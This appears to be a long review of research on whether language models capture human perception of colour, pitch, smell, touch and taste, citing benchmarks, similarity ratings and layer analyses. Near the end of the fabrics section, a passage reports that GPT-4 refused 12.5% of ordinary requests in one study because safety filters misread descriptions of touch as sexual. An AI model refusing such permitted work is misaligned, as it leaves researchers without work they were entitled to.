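A correlation doesn't show whether a model has captured the overall arrangement of colours or tones. For that, researchers use multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of similarities into a map. It represents each item by a point and moves the points until the distances between them fit the table as closely as possible. In one common version, it minimizes the sum, over all pairs of items, of

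(dissimilarity in the table − distance on the map)².

The shape of the map can reveal that notes an octave apart sound alike. Suppose a listener rates a C and the F sharp above it as 5 apart, that F sharp and the next C as 5 apart, and the two Cs as only 4 apart. On a straight line, the two Cs would have to be either 10 apart or in the same place, so the map needs a plane, where the three notes form a triangle with sides of 5, 5 and 4.

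With more notes, the same effect produces a spiral that rises with pitch and passes over its starting point once every octave, and GPT-3's ratings produce this spiral. In the models' ratings, as in people's, similarity falls as two tones move apart, then jumps at exactly 12 semitones (one octave). The team averaged all pairs separated by the same interval before drawing the spiral, which removed irregularities that might have distorted it. The main finding is therefore the jump at the octave, and the spiral is mainly a way to display it.

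Colours form a circle for a similar reason. Wavelengths of light run in a line from violet to red, but people see violet and red as fairly similar, so the two ends bend towards each other. GPT-4's ratings give the colour wheel, and its ratings of consonants group them by where in the mouth a speaker makes them. *What Language Reveals about Perception*, an earlier conference version of the study, reported the wheel and the spiral from GPT-3 alone.

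### Could the model be calculating from the codes?

A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers, so a model might judge how similar two colours are by arithmetic alone. To test this, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the codes with other descriptions of the same 14 colours and asked GPT-4 to rate their similarity again.

| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
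| Hex codes | 0.84 |
| Colour names | 0.79 |
| Words people associate with each colour | 0.53 |

Using colour names as a control is weaker than it seems, because GPT-4 might have recalled approximate hex codes for the names and calculated similarity from those. The names came from an online tool that converts hex codes, and they include "electric ultramarine", "guppie green" and "vivid gamboge". Web pages often list such names beside their codes.

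The result based on word associations is harder to dismiss. Seventeen people in Britain described the colour patches with short tags and rated each other's tags, and GPT-4 received only the resulting lists of words. The correlation of 0.53 is much lower than 0.84, but it shows that GPT-4 can judge colours partly from the things and ideas people connect with them.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, tested the objection by calculating the similarities themselves with two formulas. They used the same 93 colours that 426 people with typical colour vision had rated and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had judged from hex codes. One formula measures the straight-line distance between the red, green and blue (RGB) values. The other uses CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different.

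They compared each set of ratings with people's in two ways. First, they calculated a Spearman correlation. Second, they removed the colour labels and had a computer program try to match the colours in one table of distances to those in the other so that the distances agreed as closely as possible. They then calculated the percentage of colours matched to themselves, which would be about 1% by chance.

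| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation | Colours paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The correlations alone can't show whether the models are simply reproducing a colour formula, because the CIELAB formula does nearly as well as GPT-4 and better than GPT-3.5. The three differ sharply on the pairing test, and Kawakita and colleagues conclude that neither model is simply reproducing one of the formulas.

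Part of the difference may come from the rating scale, though. The pairing test uses the actual distances, not just their order. People rated on a scale from 0 to 7, so their ratings had to level off once two colours looked completely different. The prompt gave the models the same scale, but the formulas have no such limit. A version of the CIELAB formula that also levelled off might do much better than 4.3%.

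GPT-3.5's result is also far weaker than GPT-4's, so the best evidence against simple calculation comes from GPT-4, which had learned from images.

The models might have judged pitch similarity by recalling published lists of notes, because the original frequencies were exact musical notes, such as 261.626 Hz for middle C, which many web pages list. Marjieh and colleagues therefore shifted each frequency at random by a tenth of a semitone, so that none matched a listed note. GPT-4's correlation with human judgments rose slightly, to 0.95, while GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.86 and 0.89.

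This rules out a search for exact matches, but the model could still round to the nearest note, since middle C shifted up by a tenth of a semitone is about 263.1 Hz and the next note is 277.2 Hz. GPT-4's explanations of its ratings also suggest that it used music theory. The octave appeared in its explanations for 10 of the 13 cases where one frequency was double the other. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but the ratings suggest the same thing, because the models' profiles for exact notes were somewhat exaggerated compared with people's. Someone who had never heard music but had read that notes an octave apart share a name might well exaggerate in the same way.

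Memorization of the human data is a smaller concern. Siedenburg and Saitis (2023), in *The language of sounds unheard*, point out that the loudness and timbre data were already public when the GPT models were trained, and ask whether this raised the scores. Memorization can't explain the results for pitch and consonants, where the human data were new, and it doesn't seem to have helped much with timbre, which has the lowest score.

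### Naming colours in English and Russian

People divide colours into categories as well as comparing them, and these categories differ between languages. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). If a model has learned about colour from language, its categories should depend on the language of the question.

Marjieh and colleagues tested colour naming with the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey, a study of colour words around the world. GPT models received each chip's hex code and chose from a list of 15 basic colour names, ten times per chip. The human participants, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers, saw the colours and chose from the same list.

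The team compared two sets of names using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often the sets agree, across all possible pairs of chips, on whether the two chips belong in the same category. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones, whatever the categories are called.

| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

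The English speakers' answers agreed with those from an earlier laboratory study at 0.73 to 0.75, and GPT-4 was clearly below that level. Its most obvious error in English was overusing "turquoise", which was its most frequent answer for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

When asked in Russian, GPT-4 distinguished dark blue (*siniy*) from light blue (*goluboy*). Its main answer was *siniy* for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for people. The totals are similar (51 and 55), so GPT-4 applied the two words to about the right number of chips but drew the border between dark and light in a different place. GPT-3.5 made a similar distinction, so a model can learn it without images.

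The hex codes were the same in both languages, so they can't explain why the answers differed. Marjieh and colleagues leave open whether Russian changes how the model represents the colours or only which names it attaches to them. When the team gave GPT-4 the colours as CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, its similarity ratings held up but its naming got worse. They suggest this is because hex codes are so common in web pages.

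Later models differ a good deal in how they name colours. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash named colours much as English speakers do, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used a simpler system. *Evolution and compression in LLMs* (2026) compares more models and reports that larger ones trained to follow instructions agree better with English speakers.

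Both papers also test whether models merely repeat the colour categories in their training data. The researchers started with random categories under made-up names. A model learned them from a few examples and named the remaining colours, and its answers supplied the examples for the next round. Over many rounds, the categories came to resemble those of real languages, as they do when people perform the same task. Repeating English categories would not obviously produce this result, although a model trained on many languages might still be drawing on them.

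### Describing instruments and colours

Timbre, the quality that makes a clarinet sound different from a violin playing the same note, had the lowest correlation of the six domains. A study by Siedenburg and Saitis helps to explain why. In February 2023, they asked ChatGPT to rate eight orchestral instruments, each playing a low, a middle and a high note, on 20 scales such as "deep, thick, heavy" and "airy, breathy". They repeated this in 50 separate chats per instrument and compared the average ratings with those of 540 people who had listened to the notes.

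ChatGPT's ratings correlated positively with people's on 12 of the 20 scales. The correlation was 0.86 for "deep, thick, heavy" and 0.81 for "sparkling, brilliant, bright", although ChatGPT rated the notes brighter overall than people did. The prompt helps most on these two scales because it states whether a note is low, middle or high, and low notes sound deep almost by definition.

ChatGPT's ratings apparently reflected several facts about how instruments sound, but its ratings on different scales were not related to one another as people's are. Siedenburg and Saitis used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying properties that could explain the ratings on many scales. Three factors were enough for both ChatGPT and people, but ChatGPT's factors were unrelated to the human ones, with an overall correlation of −0.07.

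Poor agreement among people accounts for some of this. The median correlation between two listeners was 0.20, slightly below the 0.26 between two ChatGPT chats. On "brassy, metallic", listeners barely agreed, while the correlation between chats was 0.72. ChatGPT may have based its ratings on which instruments people call brass, which is easy to learn from text, while listeners rated the particular notes they heard.

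Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024), in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, used a survey of 12,369 people in Japan to test how well six OpenAI models match the words people connect with colours. Respondents saw 17 colours and, for each, chose one of ten words in categories such as taste, emotion and landscape. The models answered the same questions in Japanese. An answer counted as correct if it was the word people chose most often, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

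GPT-3 scored close to chance. GPT-4o's median was about 40% when given the colours as RGB values and a little over 50% when shown them. It linked red with spicy and yellow with sour, as people did, while older models tended to choose "sweet" for both. People most often chose "sad" for blue, but it was no model's main answer. The models also rarely chose "old-fashioned", which people linked with burgundy, dark green and several purples. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) report a similar split for 162 models that match images with text. These models did better on concrete words, such as foods and plants, than on abstract ones.

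People disagreed widely on these questions, so a score of 50% is better than it sounds. Fukushima and colleagues measured the spread of answers by entropy, which is 0 if everyone chooses the same word and 2.3 if the choices are spread evenly over all ten. The median was about 1.9. On a question with that entropy, the most popular word can have received at most about 45% of the votes, so a typical participant would choose it less than half the time. GPT-4o therefore predicts the most popular word about as well as an individual does. A model that accurately captured Japanese opinion as a whole would do far better.

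The same data give another measure of colour similarity, in which two colours are alike if people connect them with the same words. Fukushima and colleagues calculated the difference between every pair of colours in this way. The results for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models correlated with those for people at around 0.7, compared with 0.32 for GPT-3. Models can thus get the relations between colours roughly right while attaching the wrong words to them.

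### Colours and sounds inside the model

All these tests use a model's answers, which don't show how it represents a colour internally. A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer revises the list of numbers that represents each piece of text, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next word. Researchers with access to these numbers can apply RSA at every layer.

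Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used this approach before ChatGPT was released, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They took the embeddings of 18 common English colour words from three early text-only models and compared the similarities between them with the similarities between the colours in CIELAB. The match was modest but better than chance. At its best layer, BERT reached 0.26 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that usually gives lower values than Spearman's. This was only slightly higher than the 0.23 reached by a much simpler method that gives each word a single fixed embedding.

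Larger versions of BERT matched CIELAB better, and the match was closer for warm colours such as red and yellow than for cool ones such as blue and green. Fukushima and colleagues' models also did poorly on some of the same colours, scoring near or below chance on blue, greyish blue and two shades of purple. This overlap could be a coincidence, because the two studies used very different models and tasks.

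In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) examined how four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters represent colours, tones and tastes at every layer. Each prompt was a short phrase ending in a hex code, a frequency or the name of a taste. They compared the distances between the models' representations of these phrases with the human data that Marjieh and colleagues used.

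The human-like pattern was strongest in the intermediate layers. Colours formed only scattered groups in the early layers, then a recognizable wheel, which became distorted in the later layers. Tones followed a similar course, forming a smooth arc from low to high. In one model, Qwen 3 4B, the human-like pattern for colour briefly strengthened again in the deeper layers, which Singh and Chopra can't explain.

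The pattern for taste was less stable, appearing early, fading quickly and varying from layer to layer. The maps resembled the human map overall, but the RSA scores, which compare individual pairs, were lower than in the other domains. The maps are weaker evidence here because the researchers rotated each one to fit the human map before scoring it. With only ten tastes on a flat map, even unrelated arrangements will fit to some extent.

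Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) are more sceptical in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They tested six open models on colour descriptions, such as "dark green" or "dull teal", that people had written in many languages. They scored how closely the models' representations matched CIELAB, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For these descriptions, the score stayed at or below about 0.2. It peaked within the first seven layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer.

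The size of the fall depends on the sample. Repeating the test on English sets of 122 descriptions gave peaks between 0.20 and 0.26 and falls of between a third and two thirds. The choice of words mattered more. Descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while the others peaked at no more than 0.10.

In both studies, the match weakens towards the output, but the results differ for the early layers. In three of the models Loyola and colleagues tested, the match in the small English sets was best at the stored word embeddings, before the first layer. This difference is probably due to the prompts. The word "red" already carries information about its colour, whereas a model has to combine the letters and digits of a hex code before it has anything resembling a colour.

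The information can also be present when the match is weak. Loyola and colleagues trained a simple statistical rule to classify descriptions as warm or cool colours, using the numbers a model represents them with. For Mistral 7B, the rule was right 96.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The numbers that represent "dull teal" also reflect the phrase's grammar, tone and likely next words. These affect the distance between two descriptions, but a trained rule can ignore them.

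This may also explain how models can give good similarity ratings even though the human-like pattern fades before the output. The last layers prepare the next word, and the colour wheel is of little use in predicting what follows a phrase that merely mentions a colour. It could help more when a model is asked to rate two colours, because the next word is then the rating. Neither study recorded the models' layers while asking them to compare colours, so this explanation is untested.

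## How well do models judge smell, taste and touch?

Language models do well on questions about what a substance or material is usually like, such as whether lemons are sour or silk is smooth. They can answer these by drawing on what people have written. Noema's *Why AI Needs A Sense Of Smell* argues that when a model linked sweet tastes with pink, round things, it was repeating associations from its training data. Models do much worse on questions about a particular sample, such as a new mixture of chemicals, a piece of cloth in someone's hands, or one brand of plant-based burger compared with another.

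These senses also lack a handy code like the ones for colours and tones. Chemists can write a molecule's structure as a line of text, but there is no simple formula for predicting its smell from that text.

### Questions about smell

The broadest test, from Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, has 1,010 questions in eight tasks. They gave it to 21 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different limits on how long it could reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best overall score, 64.4%.

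| Task | Questions | Chance | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this substance have a smell? | 175 | 50% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Which of four words best describes its smell? | 175 | 25% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| Which of two substances smells stronger? | 175 | 50% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Which of two substances smells more pleasant? | 175 | 50% | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| Which of 138 words describe its smell? | 100 | – | 38.9% | 42.2% |
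| How similar do two mixtures smell? | 100 | 25% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| Which smell receptors does it activate? | 80 | – | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Which food or other source contains these molecules? | 30 | 25% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The two tasks with a dash can have several right answers and give partial credit, so they have no fixed chance level. Their F1 score combines the share of a model's picks that are right with the share of the right answers that it picked. Picking a few of the 138 words at random would score close to zero. But in one question from the receptor task, three of the ten listed receptors are correct, so ticking all ten would score 46%. The best receptor score, 52.8%, may be only a little better than ticking everything.

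The overall score also gives each task equal weight, whether it has 30 questions or 175. At a lower reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 scored 63.1%, and two questions in the smallest task account for about two thirds of the difference.

The models scored highest on tasks that require little knowledge of how things smell. Whether a substance has a smell depends partly on how easily it evaporates and how heavy its molecules are, which a model can learn from chemistry texts. (Opus 4.6 lost two correct answers on this task by refusing to discuss a nerve agent and a pesticide.) The last task is to identify the source of an aroma from a list of its molecules, up to 88 of them for chocolate, so a food chemist could do it without smelling anything. The answers to the task with four words come from a glossary that the fragrance industry published online, so the models may have seen them in training.

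The questions about strength and pleasantness are closer to perception, because the answers come from people who rated smells from 0 to 100. All 21 configurations chose the stronger smell correctly in 81 of the 175 pairs, and all 21 chose wrongly in 27. For example, people gave hexan-2-one 72 for strength and pyrazine only 21, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3 all chose pyrazine. Models from different companies are unlikely to make the same mistakes so often by chance, so they probably learned them from similar texts. Some of the mistakes may also come from the question, which doesn't give a concentration. A substance smells stronger when there is more of it in the air, and people rated particular samples, while the models had to judge the substance in general.

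### Why mixtures are the hardest

In the mixture task, a model receives two lists of two to ten molecules and chooses one of four answers, from "strongly similar" to "strongly dissimilar". Each answer is correct for 25 of the 100 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 got 26% right, about the same as guessing.

Makri and colleagues found that the models judged similarity mostly by counting shared molecules. When two similar mixtures had nine molecules in common, accuracy reached about 85%, but it fell almost to zero when they had two or fewer. People don't judge smells this way, since nine of the 25 pairs they found strongly similar had no molecules in common. Opus 4.6 called one of the 25 pairs "slightly dissimilar", partly because the mixtures shared only 2 of their 13 molecules and one contained a sulphurous compound.

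The model can't rely much on recall because hardly anyone has written about how these mixtures smell. It would have to work out each mixture's smell from the smells of its components, and it has no good method for that.

Chemical structures contain at least some of the information needed to judge how similar two smells are. In *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?*, Taleb, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested MoLFormer, a model trained on written chemical structures instead of ordinary prose, with no data about smells. They took its embedding of each molecule, averaged the embeddings for mixtures, and measured how similar the results were. These similarities correlated with people's ratings at 0.64 and 0.66 in two sets of smelling experiments. Makri and colleagues drew many of their mixtures from the same experiments, but the best language model's numerical estimates correlated with people's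 at only about 0.35. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different selections of pairs.

MoLFormer cannot generally replace human judgments of smell either. When Taleb and colleagues used its embeddings to predict how people would rate a smell on individual words, the average correlation was only 0.20 to 0.25.

### Names, structures and carvone

Makri and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the compounds' names and once with their structures written in SMILES, a notation that shows a molecule's atoms and how they connect. Methyl butanoate, for example, is CCCC(=O)OC in SMILES.

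Carvone illustrates why a model might answer differently when given a molecule's name than when given its SMILES string. It has two mirror-image forms, (R)-carvone, which smells of spearmint, and (S)-carvone, which smells of caraway. Their SMILES strings can be identical except for one extra @ sign, which distinguishes the two forms. A model given the name can recall text about spearmint, but with only the string it has to recognise the molecule first or else work out the smell from an @ sign, and there is no simple rule for doing that.

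All 21 configurations did better when given a substance's name than when given its chemical structure. The gain ranged from 2.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 (59.6% to 62.0%) to 18.9 points for Llama 3.3 70B (33.8% to 52.7%), and averaged about 7 points. Makri and colleagues conclude that models mainly recall what people have written about a substance and do little reasoning from its structure.

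Two other results fit this explanation. Longer reasoning added no more than about 2 points to any model's score, as expected if the fact is either memorised or not. The models also rarely identified spicy smells. "Spicy" was a correct answer for nine compounds in the task with 138 words, and 11 of the 21 configurations missed it every time. Makri and colleagues examined the reasoning in five cases, and in most of them the word never came up. It did come up when a model connected the name 1,2-dihydroperillaldehyde to a better-known relative, perillaldehyde, and then to cumin.

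Many of the names also describe structure, though. A chemist can tell from "2-hydroxybenzaldehyde", for instance, which atoms are attached where. Models are trained on far more chemical names than SMILES strings, so part of the gain from using names may come from an easier notation and not from recalling how a compound smells.

The strongest models, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also kept more than 95% of their scores without the names. They might be working out smells from the structures, or they might be translating each string into a name and recalling its smell. Testing them on new compounds whose smells nobody has described would distinguish between these explanations, because the models would have no description to recall.

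### Asking in 21 languages

Some languages have a richer vocabulary for smells than English does, so Makri and colleagues translated the task with 138 words into 21 languages and gave it to seven models. Average scores were highest in English, followed closely by French, Spanish and Russian. Korean, Chinese and Swahili were among the lowest.

They then pooled the answers by scoring each word by the share of languages in which the model had chosen it, so a word chosen in 14 of 21 languages scored 0.67. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a correct word scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek Reasoner's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.78 within each group of three or four languages and 0.83 with all 21. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 0.86, and pooling all seven models raised AUROC to 0.90.

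Makri and colleagues suggest that the languages contain complementary knowledge about smells, but some of the gain may come from having more answers. With three languages, a word can have only four scores, so many right and wrong words tie, whereas 21 answers allow much finer distinctions. Asking the same question 21 times in English could produce part of the improvement.

### Odour words and odour maps

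Language models match human judgments of odour similarity more closely when people, like the models, judged words rather than actual smells. *Representations of smells* (Kurfalı, Herman and colleagues, 2025) compared three generations of models with three sets of human data, using nearly 200 training configurations. The oldest models, Word2Vec and FastText, give each word a single fixed embedding. The next, BERT, varies a word's embedding with the sentence around it. The newest were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. According to Makri and colleagues' summary, GPT-4o did especially well when the human similarity data came from judgments about words.

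It was clear before ChatGPT that text contains this kind of knowledge. In *Predicting natural language descriptions of mono-molecular odorants*, Gutiérrez, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) took ratings of molecules on a few general smell words and used the similarities between words in ordinary text to predict the ratings on many others. If people call a substance "fishy", a system that has learned how smell words relate can make a fair guess at how they would rate it on other smell words.

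The match is weaker when the human ratings come from people who smelled the substances. *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores* (Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o-mini's scores with an older set of ratings, in which more than 100 panel members rated how well each of 146 words fitted each odour. Two odours count as similar if the same words fit both. The researchers gave the model the names of 160 odours in pairs and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 1. Over all 12,720 pairs, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the similarities calculated from the panel's ratings.

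The result also depended on how the researchers measured distance in the panel's ratings. It held for two measures, but straight-line distance showed almost no relation. Among the three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 they tested, larger models matched the panel better.

Harada and colleagues then mapped 75 essential oils using the model's scores. Rose, jasmine and ylang-ylang appear close together, as do lemon, orange and grapefruit, and sandalwood, patchouli and cedarwood. These groups are easy to learn from text, since many pages list lemon and orange together as citrus fruits. The map doesn't show whether the model can place oils whose names reveal less about their smell, and the researchers had no human ratings of the oils to check it against.

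### Guessing a scent from a description

In *Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 40 people sniffed real scents and described them aloud without naming them. The computer guessed each scent from a list of 20, including lemon, rosemary, vanilla and pine, by using an embedding model to find the catalogue entry closest to the person's description. It had three guesses per round, and people could refine their descriptions after each wrong one.

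The system found the right scent in 22 of 80 rounds, or 27.5%. Three random guesses out of 20 would succeed about 15% of the time, so the result is well above chance but still poor. It identified lemon in all four of its rounds and rosemary in none. In one case, it took a description of a fresh, green plant used in stews to mean eucalyptus.

In a second task, people compared the target scent with another one, and the system's success rate rose to 37.5%, but this time it had five guesses. Within the first three, it succeeded in 45 of 160 rounds (28%), almost the same rate as before. The extra guesses explain the improvement, and comparing scents seems to have made no difference.

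In the second task, the system also guessed peppermint far too often, 137 times in 648 guesses. Peppermint had the highest success rate, 87.5%, but a system that overuses one answer will naturally do well whenever that answer is right.

This task is hard for reasons that have little to do with what a language model has learned about smell. The catalogue entries gave each oil's source and a chemical registry number but didn't describe its scent. Many participants found it difficult to put a smell into words. No human listeners tried to guess from the same descriptions, so it's unclear how well a person would have done.

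The embedding model may also be a poor tool. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (2026) reports that two general-purpose embedding models could barely distinguish descriptions of the same substance from descriptions of different ones. In a search for the matching description, it was among the 20 closest only 38% of the time. A chat model that could reason about stews and herbs might do better on the same descriptions, but Zhong and colleagues used chat models only to write new ones. These mostly differed from people's descriptions, with words such as "undertone" and "hint" where people used "sweet", "fresh" and "strong".

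### Fabrics and surfaces

The same group ran a similar experiment on touch. In *TouchAI*, Zhong, Gatti and colleagues (2024) had 40 people feel two pieces of fabric hidden inside a black box. The participants described how one differed from the other, and an embedding model had up to five guesses to pick out the fabric they had described from 20 textiles.

The system succeeded in 18 of 80 rounds, or 22.5%, slightly below the 23.7% expected from random guessing. It identified silk satin correctly all four times but never identified cotton denim, corduroy or artificial fur. Silk satin was one of its three most frequent guesses, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that it could recognise the fabric.

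This result is compatible with the word ratings, where GPT-4 matched people's judgments of touch about as well as it matched their judgments of vision. People who rate the word "silk" draw on a general idea of silk, which a model can also learn from text. People feeling cloth in the box described one particular piece, often in vague terms. Denim is listed in the catalogue as coarse, heavy and thick, but a person might mention only that it feels stiffer than the other cloth.

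The method may also have contributed to the failure. To interpret a comparison such as "less rough than this one", the system added the phrase's embedding to the embedding of the known fabric. Because the phrase contains the word "rough", the sum could easily move towards rough fabrics instead of away from them. Such an error wouldn't show that the model has learned nothing about roughness.

A second analysis avoids that problem by comparing the fabrics directly. People had rated how alike 137 pairs of fabrics felt, and Zhong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between these ratings and the similarity of the catalogue entries' embeddings. The three fabrics closest to each fabric were the same for people and the model 30% of the time, compared with about 16% by chance. The model tended to group fabrics by material, whereas people found that silk satin and viscose batiste, a light fabric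 made from wood pulp, felt almost identical.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that text contains too little about touch. They found that colour words appeared 22 to 45 times as often as textile words in two common collections of training text. But they counted the names of textiles and not common touch words such as "soft" and "rough", which weakens the comparison. They also report that GPT-4 refused 12.5% of the requests in one of their analyses, apparently because safety filters misclassified descriptions of touch as sexual content.

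Other researchers have given models a picture of a surface and asked them to describe how it feels. *RA-Touch* (2025) gives two examples that show why a good answer about one sample proves little. A model called SSVTP-LLaMA described a hard, sleek surface as "smooth, reflective, hard, cool, sleek" and scored 8.5 out of 10, but it gave the same description of a coarse, sewn fabric and scored 2. GPT-4V changed its answer to fit each surface and scored 8 and 7.

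Even for people, pictures give limited evidence of how something feels. In *TactStyle* (2025), people's ratings of original textures correlated with their ratings of visual samples at only 0.28 for hardness and 0.22 for roughness. A model given only a photograph could therefore judge an object differently from someone who touches it, even if the model understands what "rough" means.

### Tasting real food

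The flavour test by Marjieh and colleagues covered standard substances such as sugar and quinine, and its best correlation was 0.54. Food companies face the harder task of predicting which of two similar products people will find sweeter or juicier.

In *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?*, Thomas, Yee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 41 plant-based products, each tasted by at least 100 people. Given the ingredients and nutritional information for two products of the same type, the models chose the one that scored higher on a given property. The researchers kept only the 495 pairs with a clear difference. They compared the models with simple rules, such as choosing the product with more sugar as the sweeter one. Guessing would be right half the time.

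| Property | Rule | Rule's accuracy | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | More sugar | 75% | 64% (o1-preview) |
| Juiciness | More fat | 71% | 64% (o1-preview) |
| Saltiness | More sodium | 73% | 75% (o1-preview) |
| Greasiness | More fat | 69% | 74% (GPT-4o) |
| Meatiness | More protein | 48% | 66% (o1-preview) |

For sweetness, every model did worse than the sugar rule, even though the prompt included the sugar content. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Models trained on so much text must have learned that sugar tastes sweet, so their difficulty is in applying that knowledge to a pair of labels. Perhaps they gave too much weight to other ingredients. The models did have an advantage on meatiness, where no single nutrient is decisive and broader knowledge of ingredients helps.

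*FoodSense* (2026) compares how models and people rate the taste, smell, texture and sound of food in photographs. People's average taste ratings had a standard deviation of 0.50 across photographs. InternVL2.5, a vision-language model with 26 billion parameters, gave an average taste rating of 4.49 with a standard deviation of only 0.08. It rated nearly every dish equally high, so its ratings are of little use for choosing between two dishes. Ratings from other models, such as Gemma 3, varied more, but still less than people's.

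More recent models do about as well as a single taster on a related task, predicting which of two plant-based foods people find closer to the meat or dairy original. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) tested this using more than 21,000 tastings of 215 products. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5, which received photographs as well as labels, with several smaller statistical models. The best system agreed with the panel's average on 66.1% of pairs, compared with 65.0% for the median panellist, who had eaten the food.

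As with the word ratings, matching one person is a weak test, because the panellists' agreement with each other was just 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thomas and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor of the panel's averages could reach 82.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so the best system is about halfway between guessing and that maximum.

Better information about individual molecules did not improve these predictions. The researchers compared three chemical models that classify molecules as sweet, bitter, sour or umami with 84% to 90% accuracy. Whichever one they used to help rank whole foods, the result was practically the same, at about 68% over a slightly larger set of pairs. As with the odour mixtures, information about each component is not enough to predict how people will experience the combination.

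## How can text carry sensory information, and what does it leave out?

Text carries sensory information because the way people write about things depends partly on how they experience them. People call both lemons and vinegar sour and put both on salads, so the two words appear near many of the same words. A model that learns these patterns can treat "lemon" and "vinegar" as similar without tasting either.

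### From neighbouring words to similar meanings

The table gives invented counts of how often four words appear within a few words of "sour", "salad", "loud" and "strong".

| Word | sour | salad | loud | strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| vinegar | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| oil | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| thunder | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Each row is a very simple embedding. The cosine measures how similar two rows are. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For lemon and vinegar, the sum is 32 + 16 + 0 + 2 = 50 and the lengths are 9 and 6, so the cosine is 50/54, or 0.93. For lemon and thunder, it is only 0.07. "Lemon" and "vinegar" can have a high cosine even if they never appear in the same sentence.

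Oil and vinegar have a cosine of 0.67 because people put both on salads, even though oil isn't sour. Closeness in text therefore mixes how things taste with how people use them. A fitted rule can avoid this problem, as it did with warm and cool colours, here by using only the "sour" column.

A language model adjusts its embeddings to predict words better, rather than storing a table like this. Many of the same words can follow "the lemon tasted" and "the vinegar tasted", so if "lemon" and "vinegar" have similar embeddings, what the model learns about one also improves its predictions for the other. Training therefore tends to move the two embeddings closer together.

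### Predicting ratings from embeddings

Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, tested how well a simple rule can recover human ratings from embeddings. They had native speakers of Mandarin rate 3,000 words on the eleven Lancaster dimensions. For each dimension, they then fitted a formula of the form

rating = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

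where the x's are the numbers in a word's embedding and the w's are weights that stay the same for every word. They used ridge regression, which looks for weights that give small errors but penalizes large weights, so that the formula doesn't adapt too closely to particular words. They fitted it to nine tenths of the words, predicted the ratings of the rest, and repeated this until every word had a prediction.

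Chen and colleagues used embeddings from an older kind of model, trained on Chinese web pages and news, that gives each word a single fixed embedding. They chose it because a modern chatbot might have been trained on images or published norms.

The predictions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the new human ratings, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. The RSA score was 0.54. An earlier set of human ratings for Chinese nouns had the same average correlation with the new ratings, so the formula matched the raters about as well as another group of people did. But the formula had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues fitted it to ratings from the same survey.

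The predictions were usually less extreme than people's ratings. People gave "breakfast" 4.5 for taste and 3.9 for smell, while the formula gave it 3.0 and 2.3. Chen and colleagues attributed the low correlation for taste partly to a weak signal in the embeddings, but that is hard to reconcile with the comparatively large share of the variation in taste ratings that the formula explained. More than 80% of the words scored below 1 for taste, so the correlation is probably low because the formula ordered these words differently than people did, as seemed to happen for smell in Conde and colleagues' study.

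This approach predates today's chatbots. In 2020, Emmanuele Chersoni and colleagues used it to predict sensory norms from embeddings that cover several languages, and Akira Utsumi studied which kinds of experience the embeddings of about 500 words encode.

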